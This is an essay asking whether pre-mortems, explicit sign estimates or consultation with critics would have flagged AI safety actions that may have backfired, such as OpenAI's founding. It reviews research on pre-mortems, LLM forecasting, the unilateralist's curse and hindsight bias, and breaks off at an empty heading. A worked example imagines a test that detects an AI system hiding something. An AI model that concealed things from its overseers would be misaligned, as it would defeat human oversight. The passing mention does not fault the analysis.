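# Would pre-mortems, sign estimates or critics have caught AI safety's backfires? A retrospective test

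## What a backfire is, and how a past decision can be tested

Some steps people took to make advanced artificial intelligence safer may have made it more dangerous. For example, the *Timeline of AI safety* records that OpenAI began in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Its founders said they wanted powerful AI to benefit everyone. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that if people could do anything at the time about the danger from superintelligent AI, then OpenAI had added to that danger.

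Could the people who made that decision, and others like it, have seen trouble coming? Planners have at least three ways to look for it. In a pre-mortem, they imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. In a sign estimate, they state the odds that the plan will do more harm than good. They can also take the plan to its critics and respond to what they say. The test is whether any of these methods, used at the time with what was then known, would have given a warning worth acting on.

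These decisions arose in AI safety, a field with several definitions that differ mostly over borderline cases. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects a number of them, including a 2016 description by Dario Amodei and colleagues of unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, and Wikipedia's entry, which covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the stated goal of building AGI and has called that goal risky since its founding, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare pointed out when the company disbanded one of its safety teams. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. Worry about AI risk played some part in the founding of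 all three companies.

### Backfire and sign

A backfire is an action meant to reduce a risk that, on balance, increases it relative to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. An action's sign is positive if it makes the risk lower than in the counterfactual and negative if it makes the risk higher. The risk can therefore grow every year even when every safety project has a positive sign, because it would have grown faster without them.

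An action can also look helpful and still make things worse. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The pedestrian is better off than with no help, but worse off than if the ambulance had come. The guide names AI policy and strategy as perhaps the riskiest work it recommends, because success is hard to measure and much depends on coordinating groups whose interests conflict.

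Nobody can observe R₀. With AI, R₁ is also a matter of judgment, because the catastrophe the field fears has not happened. The replies to *What just happened*, a retrospective on the LessWrong forum about AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), disagree widely. One contributor holds that the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it) and achieved the opposite. Another asks what the ratio between the two would have been with no public alignment research. A third doubts that anybody made a mistake, since capabilities were easier to advance and there may have been no feasible way to get a better ratio.

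In most of the cases, people still dispute whether the harm outweighed the good. The historical record can show whether a particular harm that people now attribute to the action occurred, such as a rival taking up a published result. A flag is a warning that names that harm and was available by the date of the decision, but it does not settle whether the harm outweighed the good.

### A good bet can lose

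Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Matched versions of a case gave the same odds and differed only in the outcome. The physician's decision scored an average of 0.85 when the heart operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all matched pairs, decisions with good outcomes scored an average of 0.70 points higher. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful version higher in 9%.

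That is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered online replication with 692 people, also found that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. In the original studies, the participants whom Baron and Hershey asked about this thought that outcomes should not count, but counted them anyway.

The decision theorist Ward Edwards, quoted by Baron and Hershey, called a decision a bet, and a bet should be judged by its stakes and odds. Information that turns up only afterwards could not have helped the person deciding, so the evidence cut-off is the date of the decision, and no later information may be used to judge it.

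Baron and Hershey accept two indirect uses of an outcome. It can teach people about the odds in similar future decisions, and it can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. If people know only that the shuttle blew up, a bad launch decision is a fair first guess. Dated letters, minutes and posts make such guessing less necessary because they show more directly what the people involved knew and feared. With enough of these records, a reviewer can conclude that an action was reasonable even though it backfired.

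### The three methods as procedures

The pre-mortem comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one new reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have shared them all. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

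In one session about software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

A pre-mortem produces a list of causes, without probabilities. Klein's wording also needs to change before the exercise can catch a backfire. "The project has failed" prompts answers about money, deadlines and lost interest, but a safety project may increase the risk by succeeding, for example when its organisation thrives or its paper is widely read. The leader would instead have to announce that the plan has made the danger worse.

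A sign estimate is the planner's explicit probability, before acting, that R₁ will exceed R₀. To make one, the planner

1. says what will happen if the plan does not go ahead;
2. lists the ways in which the plan could lower the risk and the ways in which it could raise it;
3. gives each a probability and a rough size;
4. works out how likely the total is to be negative, and writes the figure down with the date.

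A plan that will probably reduce a risk can still raise it in expectation, because the expected change depends on the size of each possible effect as well as its odds. If a plan has a 70% chance of cutting a risk by one percentage point and a 30% chance of raising it by three, the expected change is −0.7 + 0.9, a rise of 0.2 points.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a tool of this type, its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, in November 2023. The user enters a range of values for each uncertain quantity. The software then draws 150,000 random combinations and, for each one, randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. The placeholder values for a large project against AI misalignment gave a 97.3% chance of no effect and split the remaining probability 70 to 30 between good and harm. The project therefore helps in about 1.9% of draws and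 does harm in about 0.8%.

The user has to put in the chance of backfire, so the model makes that judgment explicit but doesn't improve it. The overall result is also unstable. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long human future, the expected value of reducing extinction risk switched between positive and negative from run to run, and evened out only over billions of draws. A planner who wrote down "30% likely to be negative" in 2015 would have been recording a belief that was about as unstable.

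Consultation with critics means asking people who sincerely oppose a plan for their objections, and answering those objections. 80,000 Hours recommends a somewhat wider version, in which the planner consults informed people in the field, tries to reach a shared view of the project's value with them, and drops the project if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm. The planner has to distinguish people who expect harm from people who merely think the project useless, who give much less reason to stop, especially if they have hardly thought about it. The planner ends up with a list of objections, a reply to each, and a count of the people who expect harm.

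The stopping rule addresses a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten people could each launch the same harmful project, and each has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they decide separately, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everybody, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The rule's drawback is that new ideas nearly always have opponents, so a planner who yielded to every worried minority would do little that was new.

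Where decision-makers left no evidence that they used a method, its likely results have to be inferred from other documents. Objections that critics had already published show fairly well what a consultation would have produced. For a pre-mortem, the best substitute is the private doubts that insiders recorded in letters or diaries, though using these favors the method, because someone who confided a doubt to a friend might never have raised it in a pre-mortem. Sign estimates are the hardest to reconstruct because people seldom wrote down odds, even though their arguments may survive.

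### Grading a warning

The same scale applies to every case. The example in the table adapts a hazard that 80,000 Hours describes, in which a campaign to warn the public about a technology that could be used as a weapon ends up alerting people who want such a weapon.

| Grade | What the warning contains | What someone might have said about the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harm does not come up | It will cost too much and reach too few people |
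| 1 | The harm | It could make misuse more likely |
| 2 | The harm and the mechanism that operated | News coverage will give the idea to people who had never thought of it |
| 3 | Harm and mechanism, judged weighty enough to change the decision | That danger outweighs the benefit, so brief officials in private instead |

A warning of the right harm for the wrong reason gets a 1. If the critic had feared that alarmed politicians would fund the weapon themselves, he or she would have been right about the misuse but wrong about how it came about. Grade 3 depends on what the person giving the warning thought at the time, so an old remark doesn't move from 2 to 3 just because a reader today finds it chilling.

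These steps matter because people disagree about which of them the AI safety community failed at. The question came up in a July 2026 session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good (Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), in *AMA*). Anthony DiGiovanni had given early publicity about the risks of AGI as an example of something that presumably looked robustly good until its drawbacks became apparent. Ben West objected that the drawback was already familiar. Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered someone saying at a 2015 conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety non-profit, did net harm for this reason. In West's view, people had misjudged the size of a known risk. DiGiovanni replied that they had known of it only in rough terms, without a clear idea of the causal pathways,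 and that this was arguably why they gave it too little weight.

If West is right, grade 2 warnings were circulating but people weighed them badly, and a sign estimate should help with that. If DiGiovanni is right, the warnings mostly stopped at grade 1, so a pre-mortem looks more promising because people doing one have to name specific causes.

Each grade should come with three more facts: whether the warning came before the decision-makers were committed, whether they saw it, and how they responded. Money, hires and promises often bind people well before the official announcement, so an objection that arrives the night before a launch may meet the cut-off and still be too late to use. Even a brilliant objection on an obscure blog shows only that somebody could foresee the harm, not that the planners did. The response may have been silence, a change of plan or a reasoned rebuttal, and a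 rebuttal can be sound even if events later went against it.

### Decisions that did not backfire

Baron and Hershey remark that people seldom order an official inquiry into a policy that worked. But testing a method requires successes as well as failures. A list of famous backfires can be used to estimate how often the method flags projects that backfire, but not how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose that one safety project in five backfires and that a method flags 90% of those. If it also flags 90% of the harmless projects, a flagged project still has a one in five chance of backfiring, the same as any other project. If it flags only 30% of the harmless ones, a flagged project has a 43% chance of backfiring.

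A pre-mortem is especially prone to this problem because the leader's instruction guarantees a list of reasons for failure, whatever the plan. At grade 1, it would probably flag nearly every plan.

So we also need to grade decisions that turned out well and false alarms, meaning warnings of backfire about actions that did not backfire in the way described. No backfire mechanism operated in these cases, so we adjust the scale to give grade 2 to any warning that spells one out. This makes the grade easier to earn than in a real backfire. Some apparent false alarms will be warnings that helped prevent the backfire. The man who worried about the laptops was wrong about how the project would end because his colleagues listened to him.

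Nobody appears to have published a formal test of this kind, with decisions chosen by a fixed rule and graders who do not know how they turned out. Experiments exist on the separate methods, and retrospectives such as *What just happened* argue backward from known results. Blind grading would be hard to arrange for a decision as famous as the founding of OpenAI, because almost anyone qualified to read the documents knows what followed. The cases here are therefore graded with the outcomes known, and hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was, will tend to raise the grades. Requiring a dated text that explicitly states the harm and the mechanism reduces this bias but does not remove it, because a grader who knows the outcome also knows which old texts to look for.

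## What experiments show about the three methods

Few experiments have tested the pre-mortem, and a widely repeated figure in its favour is a misquotation. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. His source was an experiment published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events and varied whether the event was past or future and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty affected the explanations more than timing did. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered it only possible, and explanations of certain events were longer and drew more on specific episodes.

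But Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, an online guide to the technique. They only counted them, so the experiment cannot show whether people became better at finding true causes. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) recommends the exercise to people planning machine-learning projects and repeats the mistake, giving the 30% figure with the word "correctly".

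Extra reasons help only if some of them are right. Suppose someone lists ten reasons, each with an independent 5% chance of being the way the plan goes wrong. The chance that at least one is right is about 40%. Three more reasons of the same quality would raise it to 49%, while three with no chance of being right would leave it at 40% and give the planner a longer list to read.

### Confidence and changes of plan

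Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and a colleague had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. According to Collins, the students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. All the students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. That recovery is less reassuring when a plan might backfire, because nobody carried out the lockdown to find out whether the solutions justified the renewed confidence.

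*Premortem*, a later and smaller study by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found a similar fall in confidence. In it, 53 students read an email that described a possible security breach at their university and told them to change their passwords within five days. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, a large effect by the usual conventions (d = 0.81). A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

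Lower confidence is an improvement only when people were too confident to begin with, and what they blame for a bad result also matters. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) tested the exercise on 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy-football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Those who imagined a bad result became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined a good one. They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. When they had a chance to improve their results, such as by doing more research, they were no more likely to take it.

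That tendency to look for outside causes makes backfires particularly hard to catch, because the harm comes from the plan itself. The founders of a safety organisation could list many unreliable donors and hostile journalists without ever writing down that their own success might encourage a rival. Gandhi's participants were thinking about personal goals, so a team examining a shared plan may be less defensive. Still, the result is another reason to change Klein's wording and ask teams about harm.

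People may also identify the right problem without changing the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), Roose, Lehman and Veinott followed ten teams (68 people) that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as too many levels, yet few teams scaled their games back.

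Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half with a pre-mortem and half with the standard military method of evaluating a plan. The teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less after a pre-mortem, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. This is some of the only evidence that pre-mortems improve what people do as well as what they say. But a decision to publish research lacks the quick feedback and clear fouls of a field exercise.

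Two follow-up experiments compared the pre-mortem with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating a plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions people produced. Among 82 people evaluating a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons under the two instructions, so the wording of the exercise affects which problems people can catch.

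### Finding the risk that mattered

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closest to testing whether a pre-mortem finds the right danger. It compared pre-mortems with brainstorming in an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. A black swan here means a potentially catastrophic risk that is hard to predict and has no precedent.

The participants worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. Each team learned either the pre-mortem or brainstorming and then had 45 minutes to work on the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a historical case in which the planners had missed serious risks. A panel of senior faculty, who didn't know which technique had produced each risk, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility and checked which ones matched the black swans in the historical case.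 Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both measures, were better at finding the black swans, and suggested better changes to the plan. Gallop counts three hypothesis tests in which the pre-mortem beat brainstorming.

The design resembles a retrospective test of AI safety decisions. It used a real plan with a harm that experts at the time had missed, and a panel could check the answers against history. The experiment is the best evidence for the pre-mortem, but it can't show how often the method raises false alarms, because no team examined a sound plan. The torpedo's risks were also technical. An engineer can work through how a fuse might misfire, but a rival company's response depends on people the planner has never met.

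Researchers can repeat such exercises far more easily with language models, but the results so far are discouraging. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions about future events. It compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variants, one of which asked for a pre-mortem. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. The pre-mortem improved the score by 0.008, too little to distinguish from chance (adjusted p = 0.77).

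*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested whether a model can predict which questions will decide its forecasts. A crux here is a question on which separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. A model used scouting reports to write nine forecasts for each of 59 games in the American college basketball tournament, and the researchers extracted the cruxes by comparing the forecasts in pairs. The model had also predicted the cruxes from the same reports. Across the study, the researchers used several prompts to get these predictions, including a pre-mortem, and pooled the answers.

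They then grouped the cruxes that the same evidence would settle and found that 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. When they randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels among the same cruxes, the figure was 39.2%. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%, although in that test the model making the predictions had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts.

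A score below the shuffled one means that the two lists contained different kinds of question. Before one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier match. Asking for more specific cruxes left the overlap at about 17%, so vagueness was only part of the problem.

Disagreement among forecasts is not the same as the cause of an event, and people may foresee their own cruxes better than small models do. CruxBench, another test that Reber and colleagues describe, measures importance more directly, by how far the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a randomly chosen resolution time. At least for these models, a plausible list of concerns is easy to produce but a poor guide to which concern will matter.

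### Adding up the pathways

The sign estimate supplies the weights that a pre-mortem's list lacks. For each pathway by which the plan could change the risk, the planner multiplies the probability p that the pathway operates by the size v of the change, and adds the results:

expected change in risk = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a group is deciding whether to publish a test that detects when an AI system is hiding something. All the numbers below are invented.

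| Pathway | Probability | Change in risk (percentage points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers use the test to catch dangerous systems | 30% | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| The paper draws more researchers into safety | 50% | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Companies use the test to fix commercial faults and build faster | 20% | +2.5 | +0.50 |
| A passed test makes developers overconfident | 10% | +1.0 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | −0.10 |

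The total is slightly negative, so publishing lowers the expected risk. If the third probability were 25% instead of 20%, its product would rise to +0.625 and the total to +0.025, so publishing would raise the expected risk. The sign flips at 24%, and few people could defend choosing between 20% and 25% for something like this.

The probability that the plan backfires and raises the risk changes much less, from 26% to 30% if the pathways operate independently. A planner should therefore write down the expected total as well as the odds of a backfire.

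The sum also assumes that the planner knows the direction of each pathway's effect. Specialists in judgment and forecasting have been wrong about this in their own field. Schoenegger and colleagues, including the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, drew their 37 variants largely from techniques that earlier research had supported. None significantly improved the forecasts. Two made them significantly worse, including one that told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. The researchers called that result surprising.

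Hu and Simmons (2023) were similarly surprised in ten studies of people, who predicted sports results or other participants' preferences and then said how confident they were. Earlier research suggested that people become less overconfident if they first assign a probability to every possible outcome. Hu and Simmons expected to find the same, but the exercise usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. These two cases do not establish how often experts wrongly predict the direction of an effect, but both involved simple interventions with quick results, which should be easier to predict than the effect of a new laboratory on the whole AI industry.

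The second result also matters for the sign estimate, in which a planner assigns probabilities to many possible effects. If that works like the exercise in Hu and Simmons's studies, founders who already favour their project could finish the table more confident in it than when they started. Having a sceptic fill in a separate table, before either side sees the other's, would at least show how their estimates differ.

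### The argument that nobody can know the sign

In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to call such work positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call".

Safety work could backfire in many ways. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, says that even alignment research, which seems plainly good, might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or persuade them that the problem is closer to a solution than it is. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, divides safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers can readily see and those that they are likely to overlook. Leaders will probably hold back a system while a visible problem remains, so solving that problem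 brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. On this view, work on visible problems may have little value or do harm.

Sometimes one action pushes two risks in opposite directions. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observes that having only a few AI companies would make it easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, but would leave a few people holding an enormously powerful technology. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. A policy might cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. It would lower the total risk by four points if the chance of losing control started at one in two, but raise it by almost a full point if that chance started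 at one in 1,000.

DiGiovanni's conclusion does not follow from disagreement alone, since one of the two people might be right. It also requires that the evidence fail to single out a number. In the test for concealment, suppose the group can say only that the third probability lies between 10% and 40%. The expected change then lies between −0.35 and +0.40 points. The group could average the two probabilities, but the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is 25%, which makes publication harmful, while the geometric average, which treats a doubling from 10% to 20% as equal to a doubling from 20% to 40%, is 20%, which makes it beneficial. Facts about AI don't determine which average to use. DiGiovanni also asks whether planners have allowed for undiscovered effects, good as well as bad. One unlisted pathway with a 5% chance of adding three points would turn the original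 total positive.

A planner can reply that this depends on the project. If the evidence kept the third probability between 5% and 20%, every figure in the range would favour publication, and the choice of average would not matter. So anyone who says the probabilities are too imprecise to settle the sign has to show it for each project. Undiscovered effects make the imprecision worse, but they don't prove that it always leaves the sign unknown. An unknown sign also doesn't tell the group what to do. Holding the paper back has effects too, and nobody can work out the difference between publishing and waiting if they can't add up the effects of publishing.

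The reply works better for narrow actions than for sweeping ones, because a paper has a limited number of likely readers, whereas a new company can affect investors, rivals and governments for decades. But even when the total is hopeless to estimate, the group can use the table to see that the decision depends on whether companies would exploit the test commercially, and that a probability above 24% should worry them. They can then ask people who work at those companies. A planner who does this no longer claims to know the sign, which is a more modest use of the method than its name suggests.

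### Critics and the unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is one reason to ask other people. In general, if N people could each carry out a harmful project, and each wrongly approves of it with probability p, independently of the others, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that somebody goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five people each have a 10% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a 20% error rate, it is 67%. To keep it down to 10%, each person would need an error rate of about 2%.

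Voting removes most of the danger but has a drawback. In the next table, each of the five people is equally likely to mistake a harmful project for a good one and a good project for a harmful one. The last rule is a version of the 80,000 Hours stopping rule, in which two of the five people count as a significant minority.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead (10% error) | Good project stopped (10% error) | Harmful project goes ahead (30% error) | Good project stopped (30% error) |
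|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 41% | under 0.01% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% | 16% | 16% |
| Two objections stop it | 0.05% | 8% | 3% | 47% |

The two-objection rule stops few good projects when people judge well, but it stops nearly half of them when people are wrong 30% of the time, which seems a more realistic error rate for the long-term effects of AI projects. The rule is therefore best suited to projects whose harm would be severe and hard to undo.

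A planner who cannot hold a vote can still learn from what others have done. Suppose the error rate is again 30% and the project is equally likely to be good or harmful before anyone looks at it. If four other people considered it properly and declined, and only the fifth likes it, the chance that it is harmful is about 93%. But the others may have lacked money or interest, or never had the idea, in which case their inaction is very weak evidence. The planner has to ask them why they didn't act.

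All these figures assume that the five people make their mistakes independently. If they trained together and read the same essays, they may all miss the same problem. If all five always make the same mistake, a vote is no safer than one person's judgment, and the harmful project goes ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. Consulting colleagues may therefore add almost nothing, even if it feels thorough. A critic is useful when their errors have different causes, as with someone from another field or a rival organisation.

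For the same reason, a consultation should seek people who sincerely oppose the plan. When an informed person independently concludes that a project is dangerous, that conclusion is evidence of danger. An assigned devil's advocate would object to any plan, so the fact that they object is not evidence, though their argument might still be good. Much the same applies to a language model told to argue with itself. Schoenegger and colleagues included a simulated debate and a simulated dialogue among their variants, and neither significantly changed forecast accuracy.

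AI safety has many sincere opponents, which makes their objections hard to weigh. Karnofsky says in *Quotes* that for almost anything a person tries to do about AI, some coalition wants the exact opposite. In global health, by contrast, critics may want to give a programme less priority, but few want to reverse its effects. Discussion doesn't reliably resolve the disagreement about AI. Wiblin finds that discussing the risk of losing control only sometimes leads to some convergence. The planner therefore has to judge objections by their content, especially by whether a critic can describe how the harm would happen and what evidence would show that it had begun.

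## How hindsight distorts judgments of what was foreseeable

Anyone who now reads the objections to a 2015 decision already knows much of what came next. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, measured how much such knowledge changes people's judgments. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some students read only the passage. The others also read a sentence stating how the war had ended. Different groups read different endings, so most of the endings were false.

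On average, students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while students who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. For a Gurka victory, the corresponding figures were 21.3% and 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and groups, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False endings had this effect as well as true ones, so the students weren't just spotting what the passage implied.

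Asking people to set the ending aside barely helped. In a second experiment, students were asked to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who had not read an ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8.

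The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered. The statement that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among students who believed that the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had. This is an especially serious problem for anyone grading old warnings, because much of that work is deciding which sentences in a long document matter. If rivalry between laboratories followed a decision, a passing remark about rivalry will seem central to the document.

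### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than do about 65% of people who don't know it. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. That converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews found effects of similar size, though they described them differently.

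FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's own work, with mixed results. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60, while two others, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Those failures are weak evidence against the combined studies, but they are a reason not to assume that every reader of every old document is badly biased.

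A moderate shift in probability can still reverse a verdict if the decision was close. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates whether Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter, when there was no river traffic. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the river. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

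One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, on whether the city should hire an operator. The others heard almost the same evidence as a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of the 25 people at the hearing, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, 29 (56.9%) thought the city should have hired one, even though the judge had told them to use only what the city could have known when it decided.

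The gap does not show which group's estimate was better. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people might underrate dangers that have not yet happened, so some of the error may be the planners'. Part of the gap may also arise because a trial encourages people to assign blame and a hearing doesn't. Under either explanation, a reviewer of past AI decisions is in the same position as the people at the trial, because the reviewer also knows the outcome and is encouraged to assign blame.

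### When an outcome is fair evidence

Some of the shift can be sound reasoning. Suppose the city thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, so its average estimate is 12.5%. A flood in the first winter is four times as likely if the true figure is 20%. After a flood, the city should therefore give that figure an 80% probability, which raises its average estimate to 17%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for having no systematic approach to using an outcome as evidence of how risky a decision was.

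But 17% is an estimate of the real danger, and the city could not have made that estimate before the flood. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their research review *Hindsight Bias*, accept using outcomes to guide future plans, as Baron and Hershey do, but not to judge someone who had to decide without knowing them. If OpenAI's founding increased the danger from AI, that is a reason to be warier about founding the next laboratory, but it does not show that the founders had enough evidence to be equally wary.

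### What reduces the bias

Most of the obvious remedies for hindsight bias fail. Kamin and Rachlinski list several that earlier researchers tried without success, including urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and warning them about the bias. Training does not reliably help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a recent experiment with 399 people, participants remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been. Training them to judge their own performance did not significantly change that error.

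The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite", which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be true showed less bias, though still some.

Hindsight bias depends partly on how many alternative outcomes people try to list. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave 79 students Fischhoff's Gurka passage. Students who did not know the outcome gave the eventual winner a 48.3% chance, while those who knew it gave 58.2%, a bias of about 10 points. Students who knew the outcome and listed two ways the other side could have won gave 54.3%. This reduced the bias to 6 points, but the sample was too small to distinguish the reduction from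 chance. Those who had to list ten ways gave 68.0%, doubling the bias to about 20 points. They found it hard to think of so many and apparently concluded that the other side never had much chance. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend listing no more than two or three alternatives.

Even then, a large improvement is unlikely. Roese and Vohs call the strategy consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found no smaller bias in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both findings can be true, because Guilbault and colleagues pooled every kind of attempt, including some that nobody would now expect to work. Kamin and Rachlinski tested a version of the strategy in which the judge told half of the mock jurors to think about how events might have gone differently. Of the jurors who were told this, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others. The instruction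 may have failed because the jurors only had to imagine alternatives, whereas the physicians had to state their reasons.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes one theory on which the strategy works because people who have thought of an opposing possibility simply split the difference. If that is right, a grader who uses the strategy might mark down a clear warning along with a vague one.

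For the cases here, the practical rule is to write down two ways the decision could have turned out well before grading any warning about it. This should reduce hindsight bias, but not as much as using graders who never learned the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the bias can be eliminated only by keeping the outcome from jurors altogether.

A reviewer can't rely on experts to avoid hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Interviews with the people involved can also mislead. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of a failure tend to say that they could never have seen it coming, because that spares them blame, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it all along. A laboratory's founders would therefore understate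 the warning signs and its critics would overstate them, though both could be sincere. People also misremember their own forecasts. In a follow-up study that Fischhoff describes, participants gave odds on what would happen during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher odds than they had to events that they believed had occurred. A person's memory of objecting in 2015 is therefore much weaker evidence than an email from that year.

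### Remembering the warnings that came true

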